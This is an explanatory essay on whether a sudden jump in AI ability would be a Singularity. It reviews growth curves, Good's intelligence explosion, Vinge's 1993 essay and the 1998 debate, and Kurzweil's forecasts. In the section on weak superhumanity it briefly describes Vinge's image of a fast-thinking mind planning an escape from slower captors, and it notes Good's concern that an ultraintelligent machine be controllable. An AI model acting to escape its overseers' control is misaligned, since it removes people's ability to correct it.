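# Would a sudden jump in AI ability be a Singularity?

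## What is meant by a jump and by a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which advances in technology, especially artificial intelligence, change human life so much that the past offers little guide to what follows. The idea dates from the 1950s, and its main proponents disagree about what would have to happen. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term, used it to mean the arrival of intelligence greater than human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it to mean the outcome of a long acceleration in computing, which he expects around 2045. In everyday use, some people apply the word more loosely to any time AI suddenly becomes much better at many things and stays that way.

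Whether they are right to do so depends partly on what the words mean and partly on what a sudden improvement would bring with it. An invented example makes the second question easier to understand.

### A jump from 20% to 80%

A step jump is a large gain in AI performance on many tasks within days or weeks, after which performance does not fall back. For example, suppose a testing organisation assembles a broad set of professional tasks, such as drafting a contract, closing a company's books for the month, fixing a fault in a large program and designing a clinical trial. In March the best AI system completes 20% of them to a standard that a paying client would accept. In May its successor completes 80%, and the best system never again scores below that.

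The two test results in the example are consistent with several different situations. The score might stay at 80% for a decade or reach 100% by August. The system might do each task about as well as a competent professional, or far better than anyone alive. The tasks it can now do might or might not include research on AI itself.

### Four curves through the same two points

Any number of curves can pass through two results plotted on a graph, but four shapes matter most in arguments about the singularity. A step stays flat, rises all at once and then stays flat again. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it becomes steep but never reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that accelerates, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

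To compare them, the four curves below show ability in points on an open-ended scale instead of percentages, so scores can go above 100. All four curves start at 20 in March and are at 80 in May.

| Months after the first test | Step | Exponential | Hyperbola | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2.5 | 80 | 113 | 320 | 89 |
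| 3 | 80 | 160 | none (infinite at 2⅔) | 94 |
| 4 | 80 | 320 | none | 98 |

The exponential curve doubles every month. The hyperbola is 160/(8 − 3t), with t in months. It first doubles in about 40 days, then in 20, then 10, then 5. Infinitely many doublings fit into 80 days, so the curve has no value by June. The sigmoid levels off at 100 and is steepest in April, when it passes 50.

Someone who tests only in March and May gets the same two numbers from all four curves and will probably report a sudden jump. A test in April or June would have distinguished the curves. The public is in a similar position because AI developers release new systems every few months, and a steep, smooth rise between two releases looks the same as a true step.

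A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten near the top whatever happens to the underlying ability. If the system in the example rose only from 80% to 97% over the following year, that alone would not show that its ability had reached a ceiling, because the test might have run out of hard tasks.

Growth can look like a jump even when it isn't accelerating. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes an example that he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and gains the same amount every year. People barely notice differences between machines that are all much less capable than a person, but they easily notice differences near the human level, so progress seems to them to stagnate for a long time and then surge. Something similar could happen with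 the professional tasks. If most of them demand roughly the same reliability, a system that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for years and then pass most of them within a short time.

The choice of curve greatly changes how fast intelligence grows, as the philosopher Thorstad shows in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If intelligence doubled every two years, an exponential rate faster than growth in most industries, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18, so almost all the growth happens in the last few days.

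### Jumps in level and jumps in rate

The forecasting group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), defines a discontinuity as an advance that takes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led one to expect. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. Suppose scores on the professional tasks rise from 20 in March to 80 in May. If they had been rising by 5 points a year, the gain equals twelve years of ordinary progress. If they had instead been doubling every month, from 5 in January to 10 in February and 20 in March, then 80 in May fits the trend and the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts relies on judgment to extrapolate the trend, so two careful people may disagree about whether the same rise is a huge discontinuity or none.

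The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes between a step in the level of ability and a step in its rate of change, either of which can mark a switch to a new mode of growth. Everyday talk of a "jump" tends to blur the two. Suppose two systems both stand at 20 points and have been gaining 1 point a month. The first leaps to 80 within two months and then goes back to gaining 1 point a month. The second gains 10 points a month from now on. After two months the first system leads by 80 to 40, but the second overtakes it during the seventh month and leads by 140 to 90 after a year. The rise from 20 to 80 is a step in level, and it does not determine the rate of progress afterwards.

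Much of the argument about a sudden AI takeoff is about the rate of progress. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. In Bostrom's scenario, as the essay reads it, progress suddenly accelerates twice: when AI can do every intellectual task that a human can, and again when AI does most of the work of improving itself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects no such sudden changes. He expects AI to speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, so that progress accelerates throughout. Both accounts end with very fast progress, but they differ over whether a period of merely fast progress comes first.

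The essay argues that a step in level is unusual because most technologies combine many small inventions and still work tolerably when a few are missing. Anyone who can do a thing well after a year of work could usually have done it slightly less well a little earlier. Guns improved gradually, from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle, but nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a fission chain reaction doesn't occur until all the parts are in place. Powered flight also came suddenly, because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Few would call AI a neglected field today, so a step in AI ability would more likely resemble the nuclear case, with some last component that makes the rest far more useful. The essay finds no clear reason to expect such a threshold, though it grants that the question is hard to judge before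 anyone has built the system.

One reader of the essay objected that the distinction depends on the timescale, since every process is gradual when viewed closely enough, and the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant in evolutionary time. The essay gives the example of world economic output, which follows a single accelerating curve over ten thousand years but, on a scale of millennia, seems to rise suddenly with the industrial revolution. The author replied that the useful question is whether events continue an existing trend. That is sensible, but the answer then depends on which trend one takes as the baseline.

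### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered the discussion before any of this vocabulary existed. Ulam (1958) used it in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his late friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before.

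That sentence is the whole record of the conversation. Ulam was summarizing, and the conversation is undated, so nobody knows how much of the wording was von Neumann's. The sentence pairs acceleration with an end to the familiar order, as later writers also did, but it doesn't mention thinking machines, a date or a mechanism. Vinge, who quoted it in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, took von Neumann to be talking about normal progress rather than superhuman minds.

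The mechanism came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that once people had a machine that was "good enough", they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile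 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not expect AI to stay at the human level for long. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

In the 1965 version, the explosion starts from a machine that beats everyone at everything, while in the 1959 version it starts from one that is good enough at designing machines. A system that does 80% of professional tasks might meet the 1959 condition without coming close to the 1965 one, or it might fail both, depending on whether it can do AI research. "Unquestionably" is too strong in either case. A machine that can design a better machine starts a series of improvements, but the argument does not establish that they keep coming as quickly or stay as large. That depends on whether better designs become harder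 to find faster than the designers become better at finding them, which the equations of self-improvement try to model.

### What the definitions have in common

In 2012 the computer scientist Amnon Eden and three co-authors looked for what existing accounts of the singularity had in common. Their overview, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), opens *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays by advocates and critics. The accounts disagreed about the singularity's causes, consequences and timing, and even about whether it was an event or a period. But Eden and colleagues found two conditions in all of them: some quantity grows at an accelerating rate, and the growth leads to a break in human history. Thorstad counts the quantity as a separate part, which gives three parts.

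Specifying the quantity separately is useful because authors choose very different ones. Some track computations per second per dollar, and others track economic growth or machine intelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson tracks the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of AI systems and adds that its accelerated growth must be sustained, since many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down.

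The break in history is the vaguest of the three parts. Eden and colleagues call it a "discontinuity", meaning a turning point that could last anywhere from a few hours to years. AI Impacts uses the same word for an advance ahead of trend. Some writers accept the acceleration but not the break. Chaisson, for example, expects machines or their successors to surpass humans but argues that, on a cosmic scale, the change would be no more important than earlier leaps in complexity.

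Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, defines the singularity as the combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and explains that the 2012 definition had only implied superintelligence. The 2016 wording excludes an economic boom that remade society without any mind smarter than a human one, which the 2012 wording, read literally, would include.

Both texts trace the word to black holes more than to mathematics. In theory, quantities such as density become infinite or undefined at the centre of a black hole. The event horizon around it is a boundary that nothing can recross and no outside observer can see past. The metaphor combines infinity, a point of no return and a limit to foresight, and different authors have used different parts of it. This account is doubtful as a history of the word, since "essential singularity" is a standard term in the theory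 of complex functions and both Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians, but it describes later usage better.

Sandberg's survey, written three years before the overview by Eden and colleagues, lists nine meanings of "singularity" and is a useful check on any claim that they share a common core. Among them are accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time, though Sandberg says few if any people find this last idea plausible. Some writers use the word in a sense almost opposite to the rest, for the midpoint of a sigmoid, when acceleration ends and slowing begins. Sandberg complains that authors conflate these meanings because they expect the events to happen together, although one could happen without another.

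Taken apart in that way, the idea yields six tests that one can apply to a jump in AI ability separately:

- Suddenness: the change takes days or weeks, not years.
- Irreversibility: the new state holds, and the world does not go back to the old one.
- Superhuman intelligence: AI has ability well beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, not in a few tasks only.
- Runaway: each advance brings the next one sooner or makes it larger, without further human effort.
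- Unpredictability: people living before the change cannot foresee what life after it will be like.
- Infinity at a finite date: in a mathematical model of the growth, some quantity becomes infinite on a definite date, which is what mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

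## Vinge's 1993 essay

In January 1983, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The prediction appeared in a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He made the full argument in his best-known essay on the subject, *The coming technological singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), that winter.

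Vinge claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth.

### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge describes four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to their computers that one could reasonably call them superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

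Vinge thought that improving people with computers and networks was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because humans have already solved the hardest problems of being intelligent. A Singularity in his sense could therefore arrive without any jump in AI. High test scores wouldn't amount to a Singularity. In 1993 he remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, but he plainly didn't think that the Singularity had happened.

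Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, so Vinge gave specific years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The evidence for these dates was imprecise. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another minority thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

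Vinge (2013) still considered the range reasonable in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes from 2003, and Vinge (2010) repeated it in a talk. He died in 2024, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, six years before the end of the range. The dates are a forecast of when superhuman intelligence will appear and do not help to identify it, since a jump in 2026 would fall within the range whether or not it was the event he had in mind.

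### Discarded models and a surprising trigger

Vinge expected superhuman minds to speed up progress, and he drew on evolution to explain why. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the result instead, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people. They could also create more intelligent successors, taking less time with each one. Vinge called this an "exponential runaway" and said people would have to discard their old models of the world.

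Vinge later explained the term "Singularity" in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998 (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In his replies, Vinge said he had borrowed the word from general relativity, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. He said the name's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite. His concept therefore doesn't include a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite within a finite time, and a jump in AI ability could meet his test without one.

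Vinge's 1993 essay predicted a sudden change, probably faster than any earlier technical revolution. He wrote that the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, who might only be adjusting a few settings on a model whose predecessors had all been inert. The world could be unrecognisable a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He expected slower symptoms to appear first, such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs.

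Even so, Vinge didn't require a Singularity to be sudden. In his 2003 notes, he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, added that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended. He counted both as Singularities and hoped for a soft one, which would leave time for planning. A rise from 20% to 80% in two months is roughly as fast as he expected, but speed alone doesn't make it a Singularity.

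### Weak and strong superhumanity

Much therefore depends on what counts as superhuman. Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human's. He imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the captors' time, so the prisoner could spend years planning an escape in what is a few minutes for them. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

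Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge couldn't say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand dog years, would ever produce a human insight. He thought that many writers on superintelligence considered only the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind was a better way to predict life after the Singularity.

Suppose the system that completes 80% of the professional tasks does each one about as well as a competent professional, but in minutes. It still fails the other 20%, so it isn't a whole human mind running at high speed. A system that did every kind of intellectual work at that standard and speed would be weakly superhuman. Vinge never states clearly whether that would be enough for a Singularity, but his comments in the 1998 debate suggest he would have thought so. He considered human minds copied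 onto computers and then accelerated, and wrote that they would not become much greater within themselves, but that the outside world would still face a form of superhumanity.

### The two essences

Vinge names the essence of the Singularity twice, and he names two different things.

In the first passage, Vinge distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's. He considers superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thinks that without it, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

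In the second passage, Vinge imagines how the Singularity might fail to happen. Computers become very powerful, but further improvement requires designs too complex for people to manage, and nobody finds a way to automate the design work, so hardware stops improving. Nothing ever wakes up, and there is never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". He wrote that people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. The scenario resembles the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's forecast in his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*.

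By 2003 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. In the annotated reprint, he offers a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that were true, a computer a million times as powerful as a basic machine would be only twice as effective as one a thousand times as powerful. In the 1998 debate he had suggested that one sign of progress in software would be engineers no longer specifying large systems line by line and turning instead to unpredictable, biological methods. Today's leading AI systems, which engineers train on data instead of programming by hand, look much closer to what he described.

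Vinge probably saw no conflict between the two passages, because he expected superhuman minds to start the runaway. The golden age he describes has neither superhuman minds nor a runaway, so it doesn't show which he cared about more. A jump in AI ability could produce one without the other.

### Three versions of the jump

Suppose first that the jump ends below human level. The system goes from doing 20% of the professional tasks to doing 80%, performs them slightly worse than a good professional would, and stays there. This would not be a Singularity on either reading, however sudden the rise. Vinge's remark about technical riches describes such a world rather well. Contracts, programs and trial designs would become cheap and plentiful, but the people who had to check and use them would work no faster than before. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, made a related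 point with "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people fail to have grows exponentially. He blamed rapid technological progress and human minds that cannot keep up with it.

The outcome could change if the system could do AI research. It might then help build a superhuman successor, by the route Good described. On Vinge's account, the Singularity would begin with that successor, and the earlier jump would be one of its causes.

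If AI jumps to a superhuman level and keeps improving, that counts as a Singularity on both readings, provided that the superhuman minds do the improving. Vinge's runaway starts when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and creates its own successors at shorter and shorter intervals. If human engineers kept raising the AI's level by adding more computers each year, the AI would be superhuman, but there would be no runaway.

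The term "Singularity" is hard to apply if AI reaches a superhuman level and then stops improving. Suppose that in May the best system becomes far better than anyone alive at nearly all intellectual work, and that ten years later its successors are no better. The Singularity happened in May if the term essentially means the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but it hasn't happened if the essential feature is runaway improvement.

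Most of Vinge's other statements suggest that superhuman intelligence, rather than speed, defines the Singularity. In 1998 he reduced his position to two points, neither of them about speed. Superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. When Bostrom asked whether a nearly vertical rise in the rate of progress was part of the definition, Vinge called it only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Near the end of the debate Hanson concluded, with some exasperation, that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes would come when superhumans did.

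Vinge was fairly consistent about this elsewhere. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he gave the creation of something smarter than human as the fundamental reason for the Singularity. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) requires hardware to keep growing exponentially only long enough to create humanity's successors. In a 2008 essay excerpted by Gizmodo, he wrote that people "might" experience a runaway if they built systems sufficiently far beyond themselves. Since he treated the runaway as only a possible consequence, it can hardly be the essence of the Singularity.

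Ability can stay level while knowledge grows, so a flat level of ability does not rule out the progress that the second of his 1998 points requires. Human brains have changed little since before farming, yet people went on to invent writing, calculus and computers. A superhuman mind might likewise stay at one level of ability and make discoveries for centuries. That would be very different from Vinge's golden age, in which progress stops. Vinge also noted that Stent had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn the forecast of a golden age.

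Hanson argued that the flat case should be taken seriously because a one-off gain in intelligence or speed makes some kinds of production cheaper and so produces a one-off rise in world output, which need not grow any faster afterwards. In *Singularity*, a post to the email list, Hanson (1998) added that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while the speed of human brains stayed the same, and that over the past century computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. The observation about computers is weaker, because those computers couldn't do research by themselves. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that there might have been too little computing power, compared with all the human brains in the world, to make a difference. But Hanson was right that the runaway doesn't follow automatically from superhumanity, which was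 all he needed to show.

Later writers sometimes combined the two. The philosopher David Chalmers, replying to his critics in *The Singularity*, defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond human levels, in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. Under this definition, a jump in ability that then levels off is a singularity if AI systems produced it by building better and better successors, but not if human researchers produced it in a single leap.

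On Vinge's terms, AI that jumped to a superhuman level and then stopped improving would probably be a Singularity, though the 1993 essay alone leaves room for doubt. The level would have to be very high, since Vinge's 2007 talk described creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A system that outdid every mathematician but couldn't design a sensible clinical trial would not meet that description.

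### Whether "unpredictable" describes an event

Many readers took Vinge's point to be about prediction. A draft book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, cites the 1993 essay as an example of "singularity" in the sense of a limit on people's ability to predict the future. Vinge's own words supported this reading. In 1983 he complained that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In the essay he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", and in 2007 he compared imagining the events beyond it to a flatworm imagining opera.

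Hanson thought this was a mistake. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought. He argued that people are capable of it, and that fields such as computer science and neuroscience already help them understand minds quite unlike their own. Groups of people also manage systems too complex for any one member. He expected predictions to become gradually less clear the further ahead they reach, as they always have, and he worried that the word "unknowable" had stopped many capable people from thinking further.

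Other participants made predictions. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and to shape the world according to the values its makers gave it. He added that if nobody could foresee anything about such a world, nobody would have a reason to try to steer towards a good one. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that even a dominant AI would probably be unable to send signals faster than light, and that there are computational problems no known kind of computer can solve efficiently. Bostrom's predictions are more informative than Nielsen's, which reveal little about how anyone would live, but they are also less safe because they depend on assumptions about what superhuman minds would want.

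Vinge conceded much in his replies. He wrote that he had only an intuition against Hanson's view, not a "killer argument", and that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a vast amount of unconscious processing beneath it, so that from outside it would look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable, but still defended the milder claim that technology in a superhuman world would be less knowable than technology had been in the past. He also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and said that in a soft takeoff their lives would depend on it.

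Hanson found little to object to in the milder claim and said the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of technology might produce superhuman minds and a world very hard to imagine. Vinge thought such minds would probably arrive within decades and transform the world within a few years after that.

One participant, Alexander Chislenko, preferred the word "horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer and moves as the observer does. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would more accurately see the change as a horizon. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that a person could go through it and remain the same person. He noted that an early embryo becomes a child, but that it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo.

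If an augmented person could follow a change that an ordinary person could not, then whether the change is unpredictable depends on who is trying to predict it. The same goes for much smaller changes. In April, an engineer who had seen the developer's internal results might have forecast the May score to within a few points, while the public had no idea it was coming. Prediction can also fail without superhuman minds. Nobody in 1700 could have described life in 2000, though ordinary people made all the inventions in between.

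Vinge's flatworm example suggests a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which no human could understand the new world however much information they had. This would be a limit of human minds, and people could discover it only by trying to understand that world and failing. Public bewilderment in the weeks after a jump would not be evidence of it. To find out whether Vinge's Singularity had begun, people would have to examine what the new system could do.

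## Kurzweil's singularity of 2045

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expects no distinction afterwards between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality. Even an AI far more capable than any person would not be enough for a Singularity by this definition, because human life would also have to be transformed.

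Kurzweil describes this period as the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, where progress seems infinitely fast but isn't. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, notes that he thought a true mathematical singularity unlikely because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. He also thinks that only people with unenhanced minds will experience a rupture in history, because those who have merged with machines will be able to keep up.

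### Human-level AI in 2029, the Singularity in 2045

Kurzweil expects the Singularity around 2045, and expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has kept to the 2029 date since 1999, and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil points out that a computer able to solve any maths problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human, so it would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test. He concludes that an AI able to pass, which he expects by 2029, would be far better than the best humans in most fields. Such a machine might well meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity sixteen years before Kurzweil's own date.

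Kurzweil's 2045 date comes from a calculation about computer hardware. AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and compares this with the new computing power people build each year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
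| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computing power per year (computations per second) | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times greater |

In the early 2030s, people would be adding as much brainpower every year as the whole human race has. Kurzweil says this would not yet be the Singularity, because it would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He puts the threshold at a billion times all human brainpower.

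AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be profound and disruptive. This is a good objection, because a billion is a round number and the calculation doesn't show that society would change in kind there rather than at a thousand or a million. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. The calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not sufficient, but he expects scientists to work out the brain's methods in time because brain scanning is also improving exponentially.

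The sequel keeps both dates but describes the Singularity differently. In a question-and-answer text about the 2005 book, Kurzweil had called the merger of people with their technology "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would come when machines were redesigning themselves too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The sequel describes the merger itself as the Singularity. Kurzweil expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and to extend their minds many millions of times over by 2045. If everyone alive did that, total human intelligence would be millions of times what it is today, well short of the old threshold of a billion.

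Kurzweil's date for the Singularity has been much steadier than his description of what is supposed to happen then. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as predicting a billionfold gain from merging with AI, while an NZ Herald interview that puts the Singularity 20 years away gives the figure in millions.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's confidence in the dates rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In the essay of that name, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technological progress speeds up because people use the best tools of each stage to build the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds up progress further.

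In a simple model, Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a dollar buys (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. More knowledge then produces faster growth in knowledge, and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

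The formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 8 months in 2045 and 4 months in 2100. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so this curve, unlike a hyperbola, stays finite at every date.

No single technology follows this curve for long, because each one traces an S-curve and levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. Kurzweil counts five technologies that computing relied on in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one neared its limit, another took over, and the successive S-curves combined into smooth growth. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

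Kurzweil's theory expects each technology to stop improving eventually and be replaced by another, so a critic would have to find one that levelled off with nothing to replace it. The theory's weak point is that Kurzweil infers the next replacement mainly from the earlier ones. Four past replacements support his prediction of a fifth but don't guarantee it. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he doesn't expect this limit to constrain progress for a couple of centuries.

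The record since 2005 supports steady exponential growth better than double exponential growth, in which the doubling time would keep getting shorter. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. The sequel reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did then, which amounts to a doubling every sixteen months.

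Kurzweil's 2045 date requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ computations per second in about thirteen years, starting in the early 2030s. That is 30 doublings, which would take forty years at sixteen months each. A more generous figure for the early 2030s is a thousand times higher, but even from there, growth at this rate would reach 10²⁶ only around 2060. Faster growth in spending would bring the date forward. Kurzweil also counts better software, and in remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates* he multiplies software gains by hardware gains. That is a reasonable way to measure progress in AI, but he didn't use it to arrive at 2045.

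### Smooth growth that looks sudden

On Kurzweil's account, the Singularity does not require a jump. He tells a story about a lake whose owner leaves on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. The pads keep doubling every few days, so they cover the whole lake after seven doublings, and the owner comes home to dead fish even though the growth rate never changed. Kurzweil explains the arrival of the internet in the same way. It grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s, and hardly anyone noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and seemed to come from nowhere.

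The rise from 20% to 80% of professional tasks could be another case of this kind. Even if it were a true step, it would not be a Singularity in Kurzweil's sense, because it would come long before the threshold. His definition requires an irreversible change in human life, which is much more than a test score that never falls back. He treats even writing and electric power, which changed life permanently, as steps on the way to the Singularity.

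A sudden jump large enough to cross the threshold would be a Singularity under Kurzweil's 2005 definition, which does not require the change to happen in 2045. If AI leapt in a month to a billion times human brainpower and transformed everyone's life, the event would qualify and only the forecast would be wrong. The 2024 definition is stricter because it requires AI to merge with human minds. A superhuman AI that stayed separate from them in a data centre would not qualify, however much it altered the world.

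Kurzweil also writes in the sequel that breakthroughs in AI have surprised experts and seem to occur suddenly, which is awkward for a theory of smooth progress. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine, and estimated that it was at least two decades away. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil's charts mostly show the price of computing, which fell smoothly throughout, but a smooth fall in price does not ensure a smooth rise in what machines can do.

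### One large S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that technologies come in chains of S-curves. But in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that the small curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off, and he thinks Kurzweil has overlooked this. The Italian railways, for example, spread in three waves that together formed one larger curve with its own ceiling.

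An S-curve is hard to recognise early on because it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. In the standard version, the logistic curve, growth is proportional both to the current size and to the amount left before the ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher. American oil production looked exponential from 1859 to 1951, then fell below the exponential trend.

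According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on long-term technological prediction, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. That description is fair, because a ceiling that computing reaches in 2200 would not prevent a Singularity in 2045. Modis therefore needs to show that the curves will level off soon.

Modis's estimate of how much growth remained has not held up well. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee" of its exponential curve, the stage at which growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Modis took the knee to mean the point at which a growing technology starts to seriously affect society. From the histories of oil, microchips and world population, he estimated that this happens when growth has reached 7% to 13% of its ceiling, which would leave at most a fourteenfold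 increase to come. Computing power per dollar has increased 11,200-fold since 2005.

Modis also predicted that the share of people using the internet outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, followed by a lull before any new wave. According to Kurzweil, social media and smartphones connected most of the world's population by 2024. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that a general faith in S-curves deserves the same scrutiny as a general faith in exponentials, and these cases support that argument.

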